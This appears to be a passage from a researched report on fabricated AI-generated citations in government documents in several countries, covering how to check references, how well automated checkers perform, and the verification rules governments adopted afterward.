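These cases show the minimum extent of the problem. Fabricated citations have got past reviewers in a municipality, a state education department, national ministries and an EU agency, so the problem affects more than one country and level of government. To estimate how common it is, someone would have to check every reference in a random sample of government documents, including documents nobody had complained about. The review that South Africa's Home Affairs department ordered of all its policy documents since November 2022 could give a figure for one department, if it publishes the results.

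## How a reference list can be checked, and what a correction repairs

Anyone with a web browser could have exposed most of the false references in these cases, usually within minutes. Checking a reference means separately confirming that the work was published as described (an existence check) and that it supports the claim it is cited for (a support check).

### The procedure, step by step

1. Resolve the DOI, if there is one. Enter it on the DOI system's website and compare the title and authors on the page that opens with those in the reference. If they match, the work exists.
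2. Look in the journal's own contents. Find the volume and issue on the journal's website and look for the title and the page range.
3. Search an index for the exact title, then for the authors together. This catches real articles with the wrong journal or year. Crossref (2026), which registers DOIs for academic publishers, had just over 180 million records in March 2026.
4. Ask the journal's editor or one of the listed authors.
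5. If the work exists, do the support check. Read the relevant part of it beside the sentence that cites it, and compare who was studied, where, when, and how firm the finding was.

A DOI confirms a reference only if it leads to a work with the same title, and a wrong DOI does not prove that the work is invented. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had the model GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health and then traced all 176 references. Of the 33 DOIs attached to invented works, 21 were valid but led to unrelated articles, and 51 of the 135 DOIs attached to real works were wrong.

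A lookup may also fail because of a network fault. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of language models in orthodontics, recorded a DOI as absent only if both Crossref and the DOI resolver returned a definite "not found".

A title in search results doesn't prove that the work exists. Aaron Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar creates entries from other papers' reference lists when it can't match a reference to a document, so a fabricated work can appear there once somebody has cited it. The checker has to open the work or its page on the publisher's site.

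One of the invented references in the South African AI policy illustrates the steps. It credits V. Karr and L. Smith with a 2023 article, "Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa", on pages 95 to 108 of the *Journal of African Law*, volume 67, issue 1. The reference has no DOI, so the checker starts with the journal. The journal is real, but News24 found that the article is not in that issue. The article could still be real and cited with the wrong details, so the next step is to search for its title elsewhere. News24 did not find it in any other journal.

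By this point the reference is almost certainly false. The checker could settle the matter by asking the journal's editor whether it has ever published this title or anything by these two people. Asking only about issue 1 would repeat what the contents page already shows. The checker can't assess whether the article supports the claim it is cited for, because the checker has no article to read.

Someone who is still unsure can ask a librarian. Sibusiso Moyo, a deputy vice-chancellor of Stellenbosch University, gave staff and students that advice in a May 2026 memo prompted partly by the withdrawn policy.

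Checking whether each source supports the claim it is cited for is slower, and writers often cited sources inaccurately even before they had AI. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found inaccuracies in almost 17% of quotations in medical publications. About half of those inaccuracies were major, such as citing a source that did not support the claim at all.

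### Real sources that do not turn up

A reference may be real even if no search finds it. Checkers would need to look for the 28 submissions in the South African AI policy's reference list in the department's own files rather than in an academic index. Reports by ministries and companies often have no DOI, and their links break, so checkers may need an archived copy or a library catalogue.

Small journals cause the same problem. According to Naddaf and Quill, some of the 13 publications that Nature's reporters could not resolve cited articles in regional journals in languages other than English. South African and Norwegian policy writers have good reason to cite local journals, so a checker who treats absence from an index as proof of fabrication will wrongly accuse the people who know the local literature best.

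In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used software to check 2.2 million citations in computing papers, then searched by hand for the 2,530 it flagged. Of those flagged, just over half were valid, 19.4% were non-academic sources and 29.2% were invalid.

The software may also misread the reference. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17% of 5,514 citations in surveys of AI research were "phantoms" that led nowhere. But İlter attributed 78.5% of the phantoms to text that had been garbled when software extracted it from PDFs, and only 5.1% looked like pure inventions. That is 48 citations, or under 1% of the total. A later version of the paper has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

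A checker should record each reference as found, false or unresolved. An unresolved reference is not evidence of misconduct, but it shouldn't stay in a government document by default. A reviewer inside the department, unlike an outsider, can ask the official who added the reference for a copy of the work. If the official can't produce one, the department should remove the reference.

### How well automated checkers work

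Software can quickly check whether references exist. In *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025), an AI system processed the 916 references of a doctoral thesis in 90 minutes, or about six seconds each. The paper reports false alarms for under 0.5% of 1,212 references, but most other tests have found far higher rates.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five free checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. A manual check had found 33 of the references faulty and 71 sound. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 467 false and 2,889 real references from academic sources and compared its own system with the commercial checker GPTZero and several general-purpose models. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) took real references and planted errors, such as a wrong year or an altered title, in some of them.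 *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) built a benchmark with 14 types of error and used it to test a plain DOI lookup and language models with and without search tools.

| Checker | References used in the test | False references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 104, checked by hand | 97% | 51% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 104, checked by hand | 55% | 28% |
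| GPTZero | 3,356 from academic sources | 72% | 47% |
| The testers' own system | 3,356 from academic sources | 95% | 5% |
| GPTZero | PDFs with planted errors | 67% | 37% |
| The testers' own system | PDFs with planted errors | 99.8% | 7% |
| DOI lookup alone | Benchmark with 14 types of error | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | Benchmark with 14 types of error | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 with database search | Benchmark with 14 types of error | 97% | 48% |
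| The testers' own tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Benchmark with 14 types of error | 99% | 4% |

The best results come from people testing their own systems. Kim and colleagues call their result an upper bound because they developed the tool alongside the benchmark. Badalova and Mayr, who had no tool of their own in the comparison, found that even the most cautious checker wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Their test was small, though, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document.

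A checker's ranking also depends on the kind of errors in the test. A free checker called Hallucinator caught 29 of Badalova and Mayr's 33 faulty references, but only 212 of 800 in the PDFs that Li and colleagues prepared. It mainly checks title and authors, and many of Li and colleagues' false references had those right but the year, journal or DOI wrong. The higher rate is the better guide for wholly invented works like the five that News24 published, because title and authors matter most in detecting them.

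False alarm rates from artificial tests can be badly misleading. When Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on references they had altered themselves, it flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references mixed in. On their references from academic sources, it wrongly flagged 1,379 of 2,889. They describe the results on the two sets as strongly consistent. This is true of the share of false references that GPTZero caught, but not of the false alarms.

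Some tests can't measure false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) used 100 known fabricated citations from a leading AI conference as its benchmark, so a program that flagged every reference would get a perfect score.

Surprisingly, access to databases did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues explain that GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database covers only part of the literature. They recommend flagging a work only when several sources lack it, and having a person check the rest. Models without search also struggle with publications newer than their training data. The sound references in the main test were nearly all to papers from 2021 to 2023, and GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of them. It wrongly flagged 76% of sound references to papers from 2024 and 2025.

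When false references are rare, even a moderate false alarm rate means that most flags will be wrong. If 20 of 1,000 references were false, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag about 18 of them and almost 160 of the 980 sound ones, at the rates in the table. About nine in ten flags would be wrong. On the Home Affairs white paper, where more than two-thirds of the references were faulty, most flags would be right.

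The software is still useful for a single document. If Sonnet 4.6 did as well on the 67 references in the AI policy as on the benchmark, it would flag about 15, including five or six false ones, and an official could look up all 15 in an afternoon. That assumption is very uncertain, because the main benchmark consists of computing papers and contains no government submissions. Developers have since released newer models, which may do better. For now, people can use the software to choose which references to look up first, but not to determine which ones are false.

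### What a random sample can show

A reviewer without time to check a whole list can check some entries chosen at random. If k of the N entries are false, the probability that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is:

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n entries from N. The fraction is therefore the share of possible samples that contain no false entries.

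| Document | Known faulty entries | Entries checked | Chance of finding at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African AI policy | 6 of 67 | 10 | 64% | 26 |
| Home Affairs white paper | 102 of 148 | 3 | 97% | 3 |
| MAHA report | 7 of 522 | 50 | 51% | 181 |

The counts for the AI policy and the MAHA report are minimums, so the real chances of finding an invented work were at least this good. If only half of the white paper's 102 faulty entries were invented, checking three entries would turn up an invented work 72% of the time, and checking five would do so 88% of the time.

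A reviewer is more likely to find a false entry by skipping those that are probably genuine. Without its 28 submissions, the AI policy's list has 39 entries, and ten random checks would find at least one of the six false ones 85% of the time. Only eight of the list's journal articles have neither a DOI nor a link, and these include all five false examples that News24 published. Two random checks among those eight would have found at least one of the five 89% of the time.

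Finding one invented work is enough to send a document back and check everything in it. A sample with no false entries is much weaker evidence that the rest of the list is sound. A reviewer who checked ten random entries in the AI policy's list would have had a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong and approving a list with at least six false entries. If a list contains a single false entry, the chance of finding it equals the share of entries checked, so a reviewer who wants a 95% chance has to check 95% of the list.

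Sampling is therefore suitable for screening many documents, as in the Home Affairs department's review of its papers since 2022, or for a manager deciding whether a draft is ready for a closer look. But somebody should check every entry before a document is approved for publication.

### How many hours a full check takes

Two NOTUS reporters spent five days checking the MAHA report's 522 footnotes. If they worked eight-hour days, that is 80 hours, or about nine minutes per footnote, including time spent writing to researchers. At that pace, one person could check the AI policy's 67 entries in roughly ten hours and the white paper's 148 in about 23.

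Difficult references take much longer. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to review 2,530 flagged citations. That would be about an hour per citation if all 16 had worked full-time, though they probably did not. Only a few references in a government document should need this much work, especially if the drafters kept copies of their sources.

A full support check might take 20 minutes per citation for someone who knows the subject. At that rate, checking the AI policy's list would have taken about 22 hours, if the text had cited its sources, and checking the MAHA report's would have taken 174 hours, or a month of one person's time. The White House had given the Commission only 100 days to write the report, but several people could have shared the work. A department that can't spare a month should first check the citations behind its recommendations and statistics.

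Checking whether each reference exists is quick, so lack of time is a poor excuse for skipping it. The South African department had worked on its AI policy since 2024, and ten more hours spent checking would have exposed the false references before the minister signed the draft.

### Do false references leave the substance intact?

Officials in almost every case, though not Malatsi, said the false references did not affect the substance of the document. Whether they were right depends on how each reference got into the document.

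Sometimes a writer bases a claim on a real study, and an AI tool then garbles the reference. Restoring the original reference fully repairs the document, because the claim was based on real evidence. An academic named Atallah gave Retraction Watch this kind of explanation for a published paper with false references. Atallah said that published literature supported each claim and that the sources were stored in a reference manager, but AI added invented references each time it refined the draft. Atallah kept some of these to verify later, then accidentally submitted the wrong version. An account like this can be tested by checking whether the stored sources match the claims and predate the false references.

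In other cases, the writer makes the claim first and looks for a source afterward. Replacing the reference is then less reliable than it looks. Suppose ten studies have examined whether bonuses keep nurses in their jobs, and three found that they do. A writer who searches for support will find one of the three. The new reference will pass both the existence check and the support check, but the sentence will still mislead readers about what the research shows. To repair it, the writer has to look for the best evidence on the question and be willing to change the sentence. US officials changed the wording of the MAHA report's claim about asthma drugs, but in Australia, Deloitte kept its claims and looked for new sources to fit them.

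Other references are not attached to any claim, as in the two South African lists. Deleting them leaves the argument unchanged only because the listed research had no visible role in it.

How much the claim depended on the source also matters. Resnik and Hosseini note that most citations give credit or background, but that in a literature review the cited works are the data. They give the hypothetical example of a review that finds a drug reaction mentioned in five of 100 articles. If those five articles do not exist, the review has no evidence for its finding. Resnik and Hosseini are discussing when a false citation counts as research misconduct under US rules, but their distinction applies to government documents too. The MAHA report and Tromsø's background document both summarised research for readers who would not read the studies themselves, so an invented study in either gave those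 readers a false finding.

#### The case for the governments

The governments' best argument is that ministers may have good reasons for a policy that do not depend on its footnotes, such as legal advice, consultation or an election promise, and that no journal article could overturn these. A claim can also be true even if its reference is false, as with the MAHA report's figures on teenage anxiety and depression. Throwing out a 500-page plan because of four bad citations would waste a lot of sound work.

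Academic publishers do not always discard the whole paper either. Chris Graf, research-integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that a journal will correct a paper if the authors can document how the error arose and show that the rest is reliable. Naddaf and Quill describe a paper in the *International Dental Journal* that cited a garbled version of a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, with the wrong journal and a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. A co-author said that the reference was suggested by a language model and did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected the paper to cite the real preprint.

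#### The reply

The best reply to the governments is the condition Graf describes, that authors must show the rest of the paper is reliable before the journal settles for a correction. Many of the governments and their contractors vouched for the substance of their documents before investigating, if they investigated at all. Graf added that false references more often reflect broader problems with the content.

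That suspicion is reasonable because nobody can have read a work that does not exist. A false reference therefore shows that whoever supplied it did not take the claim from that source, and that no later reviewer opened it. The same people probably handled the neighbouring references the same way. Cabanac compares a paper with hallucinated citations to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts". The comparison is too strong if no claim in the text relies on the reference list, but it suits a sentence whose only source does not exist.

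Officials may know that a proposal was really based on legal advice or a consultation, but voters and MPs have only the published document to judge it by. If the document presents research as the basis, they can't weigh the proposal properly until the department says what it did rely on.

The defence about "the substance" works only for proposals with a documented basis elsewhere, such as the first safe country rule, which Cabinet had approved before the suspect reference list appeared. It fails for claims whose only support was an invented work, such as the MAHA report's account of how drug advertising affects parents, or Deloitte's claim that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective way to staff hospitals.

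A government that wants to make this defence could publish a short list of each false reference, the sentence it supported, the source that replaced it, and whether the drafters had that source before they wrote the sentence. None of the governments in the main cases appears to have done so. If the drafters cannot find a real source for a factual claim, they should delete the claim along with the footnote, or present it as their own judgement.

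## The verification rules governments adopted afterward

By December 2026, none of the governments in the main cases appears to have published a rule requiring someone to look up every reference before a document is released. Australia changed the forms it uses to hire consultants, as did Newfoundland and Labrador. Two South African departments promised internal rules but do not appear to have published any. The US health department and the White House seem to have adopted no rules on citations.

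Some of the relevant rules predate the scandals. If one of them did not stop the false references, that is good evidence that a similar new rule is unlikely to prevent more.

### South Africa's unpublished frameworks

In his budget speech on 12 May 2026, Malatsi promised that the communications department would enforce an internal policy on responsible AI use and review how it develops policy, according to Inside Politic. Two weeks later, Jordan-Dyani told MPs that the department had begun developing such a framework. ITWeb, apparently drawing partly on the same hearing, reported in June that the department was already enforcing the framework and had taken it through its governance structures. Officials may have finished it quickly, or they may have been applying a draft.

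Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework requires anyone to check references or only to declare AI use. Moonstone reports that Jordan-Dyani wanted clearer rules on disclosure, validation and accountability, and stronger verification so that the department would not depend on people admitting they had used AI. No public evidence shows how officials have applied the framework, and the redrafted AI policy should be its first serious test.

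The department was also working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance that other institutions could use. It was meant to cover when officials may use AI, what checks apply and who is responsible for the result. Jordan-Dyani said the withdrawn AI policy had been intended to provide the overall framework for this work. The School does not appear to have published any of the guidance.

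In its April statement, the Department of Home Affairs said it would "design and implement AI checks and declarations" as part of its internal approvals. "AI checks" could mean looking up references or running documents through software that guesses whether AI wrote them. Only looking up references would reliably have exposed the false ones in the white paper. The department does not appear to have said since which it meant, or whether the checks have started.

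There also appears to be no instruction to all South African departments on drafting with AI. The Department of Public Service and Administration, which would be the natural department to issue one, was working on its own AI tool in July. SAnews' *DPSA to launch Batho Pele AI Chatbot* (2026) describes a chatbot, built with Meta and the company Juicetel, that answers public servants' questions about circulars, policies and legislation. It may well be useful, but officials will need to check its answers too.

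Meanwhile, invented sources kept turning up in other public bodies. *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* (Moyo, 2026) reports that in July the Labour Court halted a disciplinary hearing against three employees of the Matjhabeng municipality. The judge found initial evidence that the hearing's chairperson had relied on legal authorities AI had made up.

The next month, a commissioner at the national body that arbitrates labour disputes relied on a nonexistent judgment to let six former Post Office employees pursue unfair dismissal claims. The judge who reviewed the ruling said the commissioner seemed to have used AI without checking its output, according to GroundUp's *Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination* (2026). Neither body is a government department, so even an instruction to every department might not have covered them.

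### Australia's contract forms and staff guidance

Australia already had general rules on suppliers' conduct when DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024. Standard contracts had required suppliers to report significant events since 2023, and a code of conduct had applied since July 2024. New procurement rules took effect on 17 November 2025, after the refund. According to the Department of Finance, officials must now consider a supplier's ethical conduct when awarding contracts.

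The change closest to the Deloitte case was to the Management Advisory Services Panel, the list of approved advisers through which DEWR had hired the firm. Most federal departments must use the panel for consultancies. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel User Guide* (2025), issued that November, explains that the forms for quotes and orders now include AI clauses. The buyer states whether the supplier may use AI, and if so, the supplier must describe its proposed use in its response.

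In the same passage, Finance reminds buyers that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive. That is fair advice, but the passage has no reminder that AI can invent sources.

The government also promised a contract clause under which consultants remain fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used". Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* quotes this wording from the public service's AI plan of November 2025. The plan as a whole was not simply a reaction to Deloitte's welfare report, since an AI plan document was circulating among public servants in July 2025, before any newspaper had questioned the report.

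The Department of Finance's *AI in Government* (2026), a February briefing for Senate hearings, gave the end of March as the expected date for the clause. As of the department's May briefing, *APS AI Plan* (2026), officials were still updating the standard contracts. The department does not appear to have announced since then that it has finished.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets the federal government's AI policy, published a model AI contract in October 2025 and maintains a bank of optional clauses. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* explains that these clauses do not make a complete contract, and that buyers have to select and adapt the ones they need. A buyer who doesn't think of AI as a risk will probably not select any.

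One of the clauses obliges a supplier to provide records of its AI use, but only while it is using AI to deliver the service. *The DTA's model AI clauses*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, tells buyers to consider whether they want the duty to last longer. They should, because questions can arise after the work is finished. In Deloitte's case, the newspaper asked about the references seven weeks after the date on the final report.

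The rules became looser for the government's own staff. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) issued new guidance on public AI tools on 10 October 2025, a week after DEWR posted the corrected Deloitte report. Mallesons' *Not sensitive?* describes a shift from caution to encouraging controlled access. Staff may now enter routine government information, classified as OFFICIAL, into tools such as ChatGPT, but nothing more sensitive. The DTA's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* recommends that agencies build in human validation and keep a record of AI use, but it does not specify what a person should validate.

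Agencies must also train all staff in responsible AI use by December 2026. More than 19,000 people had completed the main course by the end of March. Finance reports that figure in its May briefing but does not say how many suppliers have declared AI use, or whether any buyer has found a false reference as a result. There is therefore little evidence of what the forms now in force achieve.

### Newfoundland and Labrador's older policy and new forms

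Newfoundland and Labrador had a written rule before either of its reports came out. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, 2025), dated 17 April 2025, covers employees, consultants and contractors. They may use only approved AI tools. Anything the tools generate must be validated "for accuracy before use", and the use of AI must be "noted". Breaking the policy may lead to discipline. A month later, the government was offering AI training to all its employees, according to *An update on government services delivery* (Organ, 2025).

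Deloitte's health staffing plan came out six weeks after the policy, and the Education Accord came out four months after it. The policy may have come too late to affect the health plan, because the province made its last payment in March 2025 and Deloitte could have finished the citations by then. It is less likely to have come too late for the Accord. If AI produced the Accord's fabricated references after April, either the professors' team or government staff broke the rule. The government does not appear to have disciplined anyone.

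After the Accord scandal, the new Progressive Conservative government told The Independent that it was "not prioritizing" a review of its AI policies. The Deloitte story changed that within two days. On 24 November 2025, the premier's office asked Mike Goosney, the minister of government services, to review what guidelines would prevent a repeat, according to The Independent's *PCs to review A.I. use in government-commissioned reports*.

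The province changed its contract forms before any review had reported. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* (2026) dates the first amendments to 2 December and the revised bidding forms to 15 January 2026. Bidders must now "fully declare all intended or potential uses" of AI in the work and outline them. The province may assess AI-related risks before or after it awards the contract, using any tools it thinks necessary. The work is subject to the April 2025 policy, so suppliers' duty to check AI output now comes from the bidding documents as well as the policy.

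Barry Petten, the minister responsible for procurement, said the province could also approve, refuse or change a supplier's use of AI, and audit it. Describing how the rules came about, he told The Canadian Press that "we're learning as we go".

The news agency asked the other provinces about their rules. Alberta expects companies to be able to explain their AI use and to keep documentation for a possible audit. Saskatchewan, Nova Scotia and New Brunswick have AI requirements only for information technology contracts, which would probably not have covered a plan for hiring nurses. Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia have none.

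The Independent asked for an update on Goosney's review and had received no answer when it reported on the new forms in March. By then, the office of the province's chief information officer was leading a review of AI practices. The province does not appear to have published findings from either review.

In May 2026, the government posted an altered picture of a woman with six fingers on Facebook. Premier Wakeham responded that he would make sure AI policies were enforced (CBC News, *Photo of 6-fingered woman in PSA*, 2026). The next day, the provincial labour federation complained that there were "no clear guardrails" (Newfoundland and Labrador Federation of Labour, *Protections for Workers Must Be Part of Government's AI Policy Review*, 2026). This was not quite right, because the validation rule was already a year old, but the premier's promise suggests that the government had not been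 enforcing it. No supplier audit under the new forms is publicly known.

### No known citation check in the United States

The White House promised to fix the MAHA report, and officials then replaced the false footnotes. KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected* collects coverage of that promise. The promise did not address how later documents would be checked, and neither the health department nor the White House appears to have announced a citation check since.

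Nestle (2025) points out that Trump's order on "gold standard science" came days before the false citations were discovered, so it was not a response to them.

The health department had little reason to change its procedures if it believed its own account of what happened. Its spokesperson Andrew Nixon told Law360 that the "substance" of the report remained the same. Experts told the outlet they were more troubled by the apparent lack of checks than by the possible use of AI. A year later, the department published grant notices citing articles that a lawyer could not find, which is strong evidence that it still had no effective check.

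Two other US measures from February 2026 are more relevant. In one, the General Services Administration, which manages federal purchasing, drafted a clause for its main supplier schedule on contractors' use of AI. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connects the clause's timing to the government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, not to false references.

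The US Department of the Interior's policy on generative AI (2026) lists hallucination among the risks that managers should identify and manage. To speed up adoption, it also suggests exploring rewards for staff who accept risk responsibly. The Interior Department had no known part in the MAHA report's false citations, and its policy does not bind the health department.

### Which errors the measures would have caught

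The table applies three kinds of measure to the exposed documents, as if each government had already had them.

| Document | Declaration of AI use | Looking up every reference before approval | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African AI policy | Useful only if the officials had admitted using ChatGPT | Catches all the known false references | Do not apply to officials |
| Home Affairs white paper | Useful only if whoever made the list had said how | Catches the untraceable works and reports | Do not apply to officials |
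| MAHA report | Useful only if the writers had admitted using AI | Catches the seven nonexistent works but not the misread studies | Unclear, as officials have not said who wrote it |
| Deloitte's Australian report | Probably covers the approved code tool but not the citations | Catches the invented books and article | Apply |
| Newfoundland health staffing plan | Useful if Deloitte had declared its use of AI for citations | Catches the four false papers | Apply |
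| Newfoundland Education Accord | Unknown, as nobody has admitted using AI | Catches at least 15 false references | Unclear |
| Tromsø school proposal | Adds little, as the group knew its members used ChatGPT | Catches the seven nonexistent sources | Do not apply to staff |

Looking up each reference works best because it doesn't depend on anyone being honest about using AI. It would also have caught a reference that an official invented without AI.

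### When nobody declares the AI

Disclosure fails when people do not disclose, as Malatsi conceded at the May hearing and as his own officials had shown.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 documents contain false references from AI tools and 60 of them include a declaration that AI was used. If reviewers look up the references only in those 60, and find a false one in 90% of them, they stop 54 documents. If they check all 100 and find false references at the same rate, they stop 90. The real gap may be wider, because an author who doesn't bother to check sources may not bother with the declaration form either. A ticked "no AI" box could even make matters worse if a reviewer takes it as a reason to skip the reference list.

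Even an honest declaration of AI use can fail to alert a manager to the risk. Deloitte (2025) told the Australian government that its staff had used AI on the welfare report's citations for a "publishing related" task, and the South African officials said they had used ChatGPT for editing. A busy manager who read either description on a form would probably worry less than if it said "research", although using AI to complete a half-finished footnote can be just as risky.

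Timing is another problem. Suppliers on Australia's federal panel now have to describe planned AI use when they quote for work, but Deloitte's staff turned to AI for the citations in its Australian report at the end of the project. If the new form had existed in December 2024, the firm could have filled it in truthfully without mentioning the use that caused the errors.

Newfoundland's wording is better on this point because it covers "potential" as well as intended uses. But a firm could satisfy it by declaring that staff might use AI for anything, and the province would learn very little. Both governments would learn more if they also required a second declaration on delivery, when the supplier knows whether and how its staff used AI.

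A declaration of AI use also protects readers only if someone must act on it. In Tromsø, the project group knew its members were using AI, and the false sources still got through.

Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University, told The Canadian Press that governments should assume consultants are using AI and spell out what is acceptable. The same assumption would work for officials, because a missing declaration does no harm if reviewers treat every reference list as possibly written or altered by AI.

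Disclosure is still useful because it tells readers how a document was produced, can direct reviewers to the passages that need the most attention, and helps investigators after a failure. But a signed declaration that the author had opened every listed work would be more useful. An author could sign it truthfully whether or not they had used AI, and if it were false, that would be much easier to prove, since nobody can open a book that does not exist. None of the governments appears to require such a declaration.

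### What "validation" would have to mean

Most of the written rules call for some form of human checking. Newfoundland's policy requires validation for accuracy, and the DTA recommends that agencies require it. But DEWR and Deloitte could both have claimed to have validated the Australian report, and their checks missed the invented books.

An instruction to "validate" citations is too vague. A rule that would have caught the nonexistent book about Centrelink must require a named person to confirm that each cited work exists, including works without links, and to record the result.

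Newfoundland's policy also requires validation only for information that AI has generated, so somebody first has to know, or admit, that AI generated it. An official who receives a finished document from a colleague or contractor may see no reason to apply the rule. Requiring validation of every reference, whatever its origin, would be simpler and stricter.

Checking only that cited works exist would miss some errors, such as the corrected MAHA report's use of Farber's Texas study and Deloitte's use of Carney's article. A rule could therefore also require checking that sources support the claims they are cited for, at least for recommendations, statistics and statements of law. The check on statements of law would have covered the words Deloitte falsely attributed to a judge.

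### Contract terms and the price of an error

A repayment clause gives the supplier a reason to look for false references and lets the government recover money if the supplier misses them, but it doesn't provide a way to find them.

A rough estimate shows how much incentive Deloitte had to check the references in its Australian report. Looking up all of the report's references, about 140, would take 21 hours at nine minutes each, the pace of the NOTUS reporters who checked the MAHA report. At an assumed A$300 an hour, that would cost A$6,300. Deloitte eventually repaid A$97,587, so a firm that cared only about this money would check the references if it thought the chance of having to repay was above about 6.5%. If the whole A$440,000 fee had been at risk, the threshold would have been 1.4%.

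Firms also care about their reputations, so the true threshold is probably lower. But few outsiders check consultants' footnotes, so a firm could reasonably expect a faulty reference list to go unnoticed. A larger penalty partly offsets the low chance of being caught.

Neither government has described a new term that sets a repayment for invented sources. In Australia, DEWR benefited from the ordinary practice of paying in instalments, which Finance's template for panel orders encourages. That advice may be more useful than the AI clauses. Newfoundland and Labrador had no payment left to withhold, because it had paid Deloitte's last instalment months before anyone questioned the references. A contract could solve this by letting the client withhold part of the fee until someone independent has checked the sources.

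The promised Australian clause on full responsibility would stop suppliers from using software as an excuse for errors. Deloitte never used that excuse to refuse a refund, and DEWR got its instalment back without the clause. The clause may be more useful against a supplier more inclined to dispute a refund.

The strongest new written rules cover contracts with suppliers, not documents that governments write themselves. They would not have applied to either South African paper or the Tromsø proposal, all of which officials wrote.

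### Outside reviewers, audits and discipline

Malatsi's expert panel is the clearest example of a government adopting outside review after fabricated citations were found, and its task includes recommending real sources for the redrafted AI policy. A similar panel would probably have caught the false references in the first draft if one member had been given the reference list and time to check it. Without that assignment, experts invited to discuss regulation may not check the bibliography, just as the ministry did not.

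Australia's new AI Review Committee gives non-binding advice on high-risk uses of AI in government, according to Finance's May briefing. Officials expected it to meet for the first time in late June. The committee might have examined Deloitte's use of AI on the welfare system's code, but it would probably not have reviewed a consultant's use of AI to tidy footnotes.

Public consultation has a better record than either. It gave outsiders a reason to read South Africa's AI policy and Tromsø's school proposal while both could still be stopped. A government can publish the reference list with a draft with little effort. But consultation is an unreliable safeguard because nobody is obliged to check the references, and it comes too late to spare the government embarrassment.

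Audits come even later, after publication. South Africa's review of Home Affairs documents since November 2022 could find older false references, and the right to assess suppliers' AI risks after awarding a contract would let Newfoundland do something similar. Neither measure would have stopped the original error. Audits could still prevent later errors if drafters expected them, but for that a government has to carry them out and publish the results. Neither government has published its findings so far.

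Australia's Digital Transformation Agency consulted until February 2026 on a public register of digital companies with confirmed serious underperformance. Buyers could check it before hiring. As drafted, it would cover digital contracts that are strategically significant or worth more than A$4 million. Deloitte's welfare review cost about a tenth of that, so the register would probably not have covered it.

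Governments can also exclude a supplier. In August 2024, Finance suspended McNair yellowSquares from the advisers' panel over incidents that an independent report later blamed on an employee who had broken company policy. Finance lifted the suspension a year later, after the company had strengthened its data verification with spot checks by supervisors and GPS tracking of devices. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that Finance can use suspension to make a supplier improve its controls. Its review of Deloitte's place on the same panel could end the same way.

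Individual staff face discipline more often than firms do. Jerry Earle, head of the largest public sector union in Newfoundland and Labrador, said that if a human employee had made Deloitte's error, "it would likely result in disciplinary action", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors*. He has a point about unequal treatment, since the accounting regulator could not consider the complaint about Deloitte.

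Discipline also has weaknesses. In the Matjhabeng case, the person accused of relying on invented authorities was running the disciplinary hearing. More often, the problem is that punishment comes after publication and depends on a clear rule. South Africa's communications department says it now has such a rule, which should make a second case easier to judge.

### Do heavy rules drive AI use out of sight?

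The Digital Transformation Agency makes the main objection to strict rules, telling agencies that restrictive policies "drive significant shadow usage", meaning that staff use AI anyway through private accounts, where their employer cannot see or guide it. When it released its new guidance, the agency added that "simply restricting access does not remove demand or interest" (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). On this view, a government that bans ChatGPT loses the chance to train staff to use it and learns of problems only when the press reports them.

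The agency gives no figures for how often restrictions lead officials to hide their use of AI, but the effect is plausible. An official with a deadline will be tempted to use a free tool, and if admitting it means a disciplinary hearing, the sensible course is to say nothing. Some public servants have probably drawn that conclusion after two suspensions in one South African department and two in another, even though Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani insisted that using AI was not misconduct.

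The known cases give the objection limited support. The South African officials kept quiet about using AI, although their department apparently had no rule against it. Tromsø's staff used private accounts while their own project group was encouraging them to use AI. Deloitte had given its Australian staff an approved tool and training, but they also used ChatGPT on the report. Hidden or unsupervised use can therefore occur without strict rules, and a permissive policy doesn't guarantee that an employer will hear about it.

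That objection applies to rules about using AI, but the most effective measure is to look up every reference in every document. An official then gains nothing by hiding their use of ChatGPT, because the check and the consequence of failing it are the same either way. The department can allow AI quite freely, as the DTA wants, and reserve discipline for people who cite sources they have not opened.

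Checking references takes time, even when a document's authors have never used a chatbot. Most reference lists take only hours to check, and much of that is work careful authors do anyway. A department could reduce the time further by asking authors to submit a copy of each source with the draft, so that the reviewer could compare titles instead of searching for them.

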